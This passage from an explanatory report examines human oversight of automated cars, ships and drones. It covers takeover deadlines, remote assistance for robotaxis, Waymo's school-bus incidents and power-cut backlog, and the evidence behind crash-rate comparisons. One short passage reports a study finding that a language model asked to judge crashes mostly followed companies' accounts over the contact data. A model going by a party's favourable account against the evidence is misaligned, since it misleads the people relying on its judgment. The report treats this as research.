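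These checks detect sleep and absence better than they detect inattention. A driver absorbed in a film blinks and moves, and so passes every check, but may not know what is in the next lane. The fallback protects drivers who do not respond in time, including those who would have responded after 12 seconds. It offers less protection when a driver takes over in two seconds and steers into another car, because taking over ends the automated driving.

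Researchers are also testing handovers to people who have been asleep. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the driver's seat reclined to 45° during automated driving and returned to upright for a takeover request. The driver then had 30 seconds to respond before the car came to a standstill. At 130 km/h, a car travels nearly 1.1 kilometres in 30 seconds, so giving that much notice is practical only for limits the system can predict well in advance.

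### Car makers step back

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first and only certified Level 3 product available to US drivers, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It worked only in narrow conditions, and Mercedes has paused it because of rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among its suppliers. WardsAuto reported that the company left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class but is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

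BMW has made a similar choice. S&P Global Mobility (2026) refers to BMW's "former Personal Pilot L3" and describes a supervised replacement that costs a fraction as much and allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h. Stellantis, which announced in February 2025 that its own Level 3 system was ready, has shelved it, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

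The minute of driving that a Level 3 system has to handle alone helps explain its cost. The manufacturer pays for sensors, backup brakes and steering, and extensive testing, but the customer can look away only on certain roads at certain speeds. A Level 2 system can work on many more roads because the driver remains responsible for noticing its mistakes.

In November, Mercedes announced a hands-free system for motorways at up to 130 km/h, due in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* that drivers must always be ready to take over. Their job is harder than at Level 3 in that they have to detect failures the system has not recognised and may get no request to take over. However, a driver who is watching already knows what the traffic is doing, which makes taking over easier.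 Mean takeover times in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected were shorter at Level 2 than at Level 3 and above. This advantage disappears if the driver stops watching, and hands-free steering gives the driver one less thing to do.

### Response deadlines on ships

A ship's crew usually has minutes to respond where a car's driver has seconds, so a handover can work even if the officer is not at the controls. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and colleagues at SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian research institute, have turned this into a design rule for autonomous ships that compares two times. The maximum response time is the longest the crew can take to reach the controls, understand the situation and act. The response deadline is the shortest time between the system's alert and when a person must have taken over. The crew may leave the controls only while the deadline is longer than the maximum response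 time.

Suppose an alert wakes an officer who needs up to 3 minutes to reach the bridge, 5 to understand the traffic and 2 to choose and order a manoeuvre, or 10 in total. If another ship is 6 nautical miles away at the time of the alert and the two are approaching head-on at 15 knots each, they will meet in 12 minutes. If the turn must begin at least 4 minutes before that, the officer has 8 minutes to order it and could be 2 minutes too late.

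| Situation | Deadline | Maximum response time | Handover works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 6 miles, officer in cabin | 8 min | 10 min | No |
| Alert at 6 miles, officer on the bridge | 8 min | 7 min | Yes |
| Alert at 12 miles, officer in cabin | 20 min | 10 min | Yes |
| Alert at 6 miles, own ship at 5 knots, officer in cabin | 14 min | 10 min | Yes |

The last row shows that a ship can lengthen its deadline by slowing down. It can let the officer rest and still allow enough time for a handover in traffic, for example by reducing speed before entering busy water or calling the officer to the bridge early.

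Rødseth's rule uses a maximum response time instead of an average, so it accounts for slow responses that an average would hide. But it is hard to establish a maximum for a person. An officer who is ill may never arrive, so the ship still needs a fallback state. The deadline also depends on the system detecting when it has reached its limits. If the software misclassifies a tug and its tow as two separate ships, it may not alert the officer in the cabin.

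### "Always able and prepared"

Under IMO's voluntary Code, the crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous ship should "always be able and prepared" to take over its autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, because IMO sees limitations in operating such a ship without any human interaction. Taken literally, this calls for constant readiness, which people find hard to sustain when almost nothing happens.

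In a classic 1940s study of why radar operators missed signals, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge drew on this work when she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging source for more than about half an hour, which is far shorter than the four hours a ship's watch commonly lasts.

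A bridge officer's work is more varied than Mackworth's test, with radio calls, paperwork and a view out of the window, so his percentages do not apply directly to that job. Sleepiness also affects car drivers. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of reminders that combine scent and sound, used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving because long periods with little to do can reduce readiness.

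Conventional ships already guard against an officer falling asleep with a bridge watch alarm, which sounds if the officer shows no activity for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes. At the longest setting, the two ships in the example could start 6 miles apart and collide before the alarm sounded. The alarm also detects only activity, so an officer can silence it at regular intervals without looking at the radar.

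Other provisions of the Code make the demand more realistic. IMO expects the system to give an alert when a critical function is about to leave its design domain, and expects the crew to have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish awareness before they assume control. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. But IMO does not specify how many minutes count as "ample time", so a designer could claim to comply without measuring how long a crew takes to establish awareness.

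Rødseth's rule could provide the missing deadline. "Prepared" would then mean able to take over within that deadline, so an officer could rest in a cabin when it is 20 minutes but not when it is 8. The company would have to show in unannounced drills, including at night, that its officers can do this, and count those who arrived late or misread the traffic. The same test would suit a master ashore if the delay of the communications link were added to the response time.

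This interpretation works for limits that the system recognises. Someone still has to watch for errors that it does not recognise, and the evidence on vigilance is a reason not to rely on that person for hours at a time. IMO asks companies to design watchkeeping duties that maintain "operational attentiveness". One way is to have the officer do part of the navigation, such as plotting other ships independently and comparing the results with the software's, or steering through a quiet stretch of each voyage. Both tasks would also preserve some of the skill that Bainbridge expected automation to erode, but less of the work would be automated.

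## Asking a person at a distance

A driverless taxi can send a question to someone in an office who can see its camera feeds. That person may be in another state or on another continent, and may be helping a different car a minute later. How much of the decision passes to them depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the distant person does | What the vehicle still does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Interprets the pictures, decides, steers and brakes | Senses, carries out the commands and may enforce limits such as a top speed |
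| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | Senses, decides whether to use the answer, and does all the driving |
| Monitoring | Watches one or more vehicles for problems | Everything, until the person intervenes |

Remote control leaves the vehicle with little more than sensing, the first of the four stages. Remote assistance gives a person a small part of the analysis, such as judging whether a bag is empty, or of the decision, such as choosing which side of a parked van to pass. Monitoring transfers nothing to the person until something goes wrong, but the person has to notice the problem without a prompt, a kind of task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly.

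In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these they use. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that the staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can give advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Most of the others described similar limits. The exception was Tesla, whose staff may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort.

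Waymo wrote in a letter that it does not use remote driving. But it has built a tool that lets a remote agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle. According to the letter, nobody has used the tool outside training. Ordering a car to move at a set angle is more than advice, even at that speed, so the boundary between assistance and control is not sharp.

### The school bus in Austin

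At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi that was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

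Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported for Reuters that the taxi sent its question because other cars were passing the bus. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say what prompted the question. If Reuters is right, the software used the behaviour of drivers who were breaking the law as evidence about the bus.

The taxi's first response was correct, and it broke the law only after a person had answered. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither explanation is likely, because the agent worked in Michigan and the typical delay from Waymo's US centres is about 0.15 seconds, much less time than a bus takes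 to load its passengers.

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A car coming out of a side street stopped, then drove round the front of a bus and along its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. A school district letter from Austin, quoted by NPR (2025), described a car that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road".

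By 24 November the district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend operations but filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to make room. In those cases, the software put the rule to keep out of the bus's way ahead of the rule to stay still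 while the bus was loading.

Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before the recall. The recall listed 12 citations and no collisions. But the violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 23 when the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

The car on East Oltorf Street seems to have committed the same violation for a different reason. It had stopped and sent a request for help, then moved after receiving a wrong answer. Correcting the priority of the two rules would not have prevented that.

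A new NHTSA inquiry will assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. It would help to know how many of these later incidents involved an agent's answer, because a software update cannot correct staff mistakes.

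Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation requires someone to record the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2028.

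### When to trust the answer

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo described a car that waited to follow a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. This safeguard works for obstacles, because a car can measure whether a path is clear. In Austin the path past the bus may well have been clear, but the mistake was about which rule applied, and the car had requested help with that question.

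A car does not have to choose between its sensors and the agent, because it can combine them. Suppose its cameras put the chance that the bus's signals are active at 95%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the two make independent errors, the chance after a "No" is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

The agent is now more likely to be right than the cameras, but whether the car should go also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If passing a bus that is loading children is 100 times as harmful as waiting needlessly behind one that is not, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading children is below about 1%. After a single "No", the chance is still well above that, so the car should wait, even though "No" is the likelier answer. A second "No" from another agent would lower the chance to 0.8%, which is just low enough.

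Two agents looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake, so the second opinion should be based on a different kind of evidence where possible. Koopman mentions that online apps track the positions of school buses. Such an app could confirm that the vehicle was a school bus on its route, though it would not show whether the lights were flashing.

The same reasoning supports treating the two answers differently. The car can accept a "Yes" at once because it then stays where it is, but it should need stronger support for a "No", which sends it past children who may be crossing. This rule causes some unnecessary waiting, and a car that waits too long in a traffic lane becomes a hazard. Caution is reasonable here because a bus stop usually lasts only a minute or so.

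A human answer deserves more weight when the sensors provide little useful information, for example when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. If the estimated chance of active signals based on the camera images had been only 50%, one "No" would have reduced it to 2%.

The 98% in this example is an assumption, and the true figure would be hard to establish. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, but an average over all requests includes easy ones, such as whether a car is clean inside, so accuracy on school buses could be much lower. The wording of the prompt may also matter, because a "No" to "Is this a school bus with active signals?" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. With two separate questions, the car could easily have checked a "No" to the first against its own cameras.

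### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for a remote human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

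Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of cars stalled and some blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

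Such a backlog can grow quickly. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, they make 500 requests an hour. At 30 seconds per request, one agent can answer 120 an hour, so 10 agents can answer 1,200 and are busy less than half the time on an ordinary day. If a power cut increases requests tenfold, 5,000 arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 3,800 an hour. After 15 minutes, 950 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 48 minutes to reach an agent.

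In practice the backlog would level off and stay shorter than the first calculation suggests, because a waiting car sends no new requests. In the surge, each moving car sends a request every 12 minutes, so the agents can keep up with only about 240 moving cars, which send 1,200 requests an hour. The other 760, about three quarters of the fleet, block traffic while they wait in the street for about 38 minutes at a time.

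Keeping up with the full surge would take 42 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Alternatively, the software could settle 76% of the requests itself, leaving few enough for 10 agents to handle. Waymo is moving in this direction by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller.

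This should reduce the waiting, but it also removes a check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents prevented a mistake at a dark junction, which Waymo has not published. If agents nearly always answered "go ahead", the confirmations caused more trouble than they prevented.

The total work that day may not have been large. If the cars had sent one 30-second request at each of the 7,000 signals, answering them all would have taken about 58 hours, or 50 minutes for each of 70 agents. The trouble came from many requests arriving at once, and perhaps from cars stuck in gridlock that needed more than a quick confirmation. A company that plans its staffing from daily averages will miss these peaks, because one event can make hundreds of cars request help at the same moment.

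### What companies told the Senate

Waymo was the only company to say how many people it has on duty. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At 30 seconds per request, they could answer each car about once every 21 minutes. Their capacity is probably lower, since some handle collisions and talk to the police, which takes far longer.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
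|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences, and argued that the distance adds to the delay. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an agent is giving advice. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and most of that is the time a person takes to look and respond. It would be more useful to measure how old the picture is when the car acts on the answer. If an agent takes five seconds to confirm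 that a bus has its lights off, the bus driver may have switched them on in the meantime.

Delay matters much more for remote control. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, and another 4.5 metres if the person takes a second to react.

The objection about licences is stronger, because an agent may have to recognise a situation that local traffic law treats specially. Waymo replies that it trains overseas agents in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks for US staff. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan, so using only US-based agents would not have prevented that mistake.

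Working conditions also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the raw number "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, because the software resolves most requests before an agent answers. That is a reasonable point about driving ability, which crash records measure better, but it doesn't justify withholding a number needed to estimate whether the staff could cope with another power cut.

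Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has risen or fallen.

When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings on 31 March, it also announced a request for NHTSA to investigate and plans for a law on the location, qualifications and delay of remote staff, including reporting requirements. The reporting requirements would probably do more for safety than a rule about location.

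### One operator, several ships

A person ashore who takes command of a ship needs to understand much more than an agent who answers one question about a bus. The operator ashore needs at least the 7 minutes that the bridge officer needed in the earlier example, and may be busy with another ship when the alert arrives. If finishing with the other ship takes up to 10 minutes, the maximum response time rises from 7 minutes to 17. That is fast enough for an alert at 12 miles, which allows 20 minutes, but not for one at 6 miles, which allows 8.

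The risk that two ships will need an operator's attention at once grows quickly with the number of ships. This happens, for example, if each ship needs an operator's full attention for one hour in every 24, at random times.

| Ships per operator | Time per day when two or more need attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 minutes |
| 5 | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 90 minutes |

Five times as many ships produce 36 times as much overlap. The real overlap would be worse for ships in the same area, because fog or a storm affects them all at once.

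Under IMO's voluntary Code, a remote operations centre should have a separate certificate for every autonomous ship it operates, with a record of the communications link quality that the ship's flag state has accepted. It should also have a separate document for each ship setting out the minimum staff needed. This minimum should account for degraded states, fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation.

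A centre that runs several ships also needs a plan for sharing out the watches, and every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve it. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, its original approval may need a review. This is slower than how robotaxi companies add cars, but someone has to consider before the ship sails whether the same people can handle the extra work.

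Lost contact is the hardest case for such a plan. A ship that loses its link can enter a fallback state by itself, but if the centre's own connection fails, all its ships may enter that state at once. When the link returns, an operator who needs 5 minutes to understand each ship will need 25 minutes for five ships. The last ship must be able to wait safely that long, or the centre must call in more people.

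### One pilot, many drones

Delivery companies want one pilot to oversee many drones, since paying a pilot for each parcel would make the service expensive. The FAA's 2016 rules for small drones allowed a person to fly only one at a time without a waiver. Researchers call the number of vehicles one person can manage "fan-out", and estimate it with a simple formula:

N = T / I + 1

Here T is how long a vehicle can operate without attention, and I is how long the person spends on it each time. If a drone can fly for 9.5 minutes alone and then needs 30 seconds of the pilot's time, N = 9.5 / 0.5 + 1 = 20.

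This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need attention one after another at even intervals. It also leaves out the time a pilot takes to work out what is happening with a drone they have not checked for several minutes. A limit measured in one experiment applies to another operation only if T and I are similar. A pilot who only approves landing spots can oversee far more drones than one who has to watch for other aircraft.

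Suppose a thunderstorm closes the base while all 20 drones are in the air, and the pilot needs 30 seconds to choose a landing place for each. The last drone gets its answer after 10 minutes. If each has only 8 minutes of battery left, the pilot can choose places for only 16 of them in time, and the other four have to land without help. A single command for all 20 to land would be faster, but some drones may be over water or a busy road.

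A stopped taxi can wait 38 minutes for an answer and at worst block a street, but a hovering drone drains its battery while it waits. A company should therefore base the number of drones per pilot on how many can land safely without help if they all run into trouble at once, rather than on the much higher number a pilot can manage on a quiet day.

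## Whether the system decides more safely than a person

Remote staff answer only a few of the questions that arise on a drive, so a driverless taxi's safety depends mostly on what its software decides on its own. "Safer than a human driver" can mean that the taxi crashes less often per mile, that it responds better in a given emergency, or that it causes no new kinds of harm. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a car might brake sooner than any person could but approach a school faster than a careful driver would.

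### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
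|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals follow from the counts. The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

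Waymo builds that benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

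The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes makes sense because a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. This excluded the scrapes that a robotaxi company must report but a human driver would ignore.

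Sixty-four crashes of driverless Waymo cars remained over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

Both analyses rely on Waymo for mileage and descriptions of its crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage and allowed it to include other companies. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the other vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

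Jang also found that company crash descriptions can mislead a language model asked to decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7. It tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore used the contact data for the rear-end result. Human readers such as Teoh and colleagues may be harder to mislead, but they had to rely on the same descriptions.

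### Average drivers, easy roads and empty cars

One objection is that the benchmark is easy to beat because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If these drivers accounted for half of all injury crashes but only 10% of the miles, everyone else's crash rate would be 0.5 / 0.9 = 56% of the average, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 68% compared with them. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures, because nobody records how many miles people drive while impaired or distracted.

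Waymo's taxis are also newer than most cars, but their age explains very little of the difference in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

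Where the taxis drive matters more. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's cities also have little snow. In the IIHS data, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS excluded freeways for both groups but could not match the remaining roads by speed limit.

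In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives most weight to the streets its taxis use. The IIHS figure has no such correction and covers a much wider area, including Oakland. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, and the IIHS figures imply about 76%. When IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, the reduction was only 35%. All three comparisons show fewer crashes for Waymo, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than a single percentage suggests.

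Many of the taxis also have nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of human-driven and driverless cars injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by the same 82%. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they probably make the injury figures look somewhat better.

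These findings do not apply to automated driving in general. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. Most other companies do not publish enough mileage to calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the organization's president described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair reading of the evidence.

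### Why deaths take so many miles

In 2023, US roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. If a system were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be

P = exp(−1.26 × 10⁻⁸ × n)

To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%:

n = ln(20) / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 238 million miles

Waymo has now driven further than that, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and each death raises the distance required. The national rate also doesn't quite match Waymo's figures, because it counts deaths, while Waymo counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash. A two-car collision that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements in a fatal crash. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 2.2 such involvements per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways.

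| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.26 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 376 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 500 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 615 million | 352 million |

Waymo has had three crashes with serious injury or death, so probably no more than three were fatal. One fatal crash in 271 million miles would still be a statistically significant improvement on the local rate, but two would not. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately.

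With so few cases, it also matters which crashes are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo taxi in the opposite lane, and that he died. A count of every crash involving an autonomous car includes this one, even if the taxi could not have prevented it. Excluding such crashes would require someone to judge fault in each crash, for human drivers as well as autonomous cars.

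A smaller improvement would take much longer to detect. If a system's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, and human drivers would have caused m deaths over the same distance, the expected difference is 0.2m deaths. That difference has to exceed about 1.645√m to be statistically significant, so m must be at least 68, which corresponds to about 5.4 billion miles at the national rate. Even then, the test would detect the improvement only about half the time. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 25 years to drive 5.4 billion miles, and the software that drove the early miles would no longer be in use by then.

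Simulation is a quicker way to compare software with human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but crashes between human drivers don't include the mistakes that only software makes.

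### Harms that crash rates miss

Some of those mistakes have already happened on the road. A Cruise taxi dragged a woman under it, and Waymo cars passed school buses. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after several Waymo cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

People also drive into roadworks and pass stopped school buses, but one driver's bad habit affects one car, while a bad software release can put the same error into thousands of cars at once. If a release caused one serious injury every 10 million miles and the fleet drove 50 million miles a quarter, it would seriously injure five people in three months. That is more than the total in Waymo's record so far, yet the fleet would still be safer than human drivers on average. An average over many years and software versions can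 therefore hide a serious defect that engineers could fix.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the taxi, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. If two other cars collide while swerving around a taxi that has stopped in a bad place, the crash is not counted against the taxi. Crash rates also do not include delays, such as an ambulance held up behind a stalled car. Such harms are unlikely to cancel out 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, but regulators need to count them separately to find out.

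### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi let a passenger out in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty taxi then turned the corner and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five cars were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a 9-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

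Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the taxi had slowed to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) when it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The 14 mph estimate comes from a model of a driver whom Waymo calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

A model of an alert human driver starts from the moment the danger becomes visible, adds the time the driver needs to respond, and calculates how much speed the driver would lose by braking. UN Regulation No. 157 contains a simple version for cars that cut in from the next lane. It allows the driver 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. More elaborate models vary the response time with the situation, since people respond faster to a sudden, obvious danger than to one that develops gradually.

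A small error in the assumed human response time would change this comparison a great deal. If the taxi and the model driver both brake at 8 m/s², the taxi needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the model driver needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The taxi must therefore have started braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, earlier. That is a plausible advantage for software. Waymo says its model is peer-reviewed.

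A more basic criticism is that the model puts the human driver in the same place at the same speed, when a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

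The taxi was well below the 25 mph limit at the point of the collision, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the taxi had still been doing 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before it reached the girl.

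A human driver who reacted more slowly than the taxi could also have avoided the collision by driving at a lower speed. If the taxi took half a second to start braking after she appeared, the model driver would have taken about three quarters of a second. That driver could still have stopped in time from about 13 mph, 4 mph slower than the taxi was going. The taxi's faster response made the collision less severe but didn't prevent it.

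Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, and many people would have driven faster than 17 mph. But careful drivers expect children to make this kind of mistake, and a queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a strong sign that children are about to get out. The taxi had itself just dropped off a passenger there. The collision is good evidence that Waymo's software brakes quickly, but it does little to show that the software drives as carefully as a good human driver.

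Investigators could settle part of the question by measuring how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time. If the most careful tenth of drivers go 12 mph, then 17 mph was too fast for a system that is supposed to match them.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules approved in June require a system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The official standard is a "competent and careful" driver rather than an average one, and the rules do not define it by a maximum crash rate or a response time.

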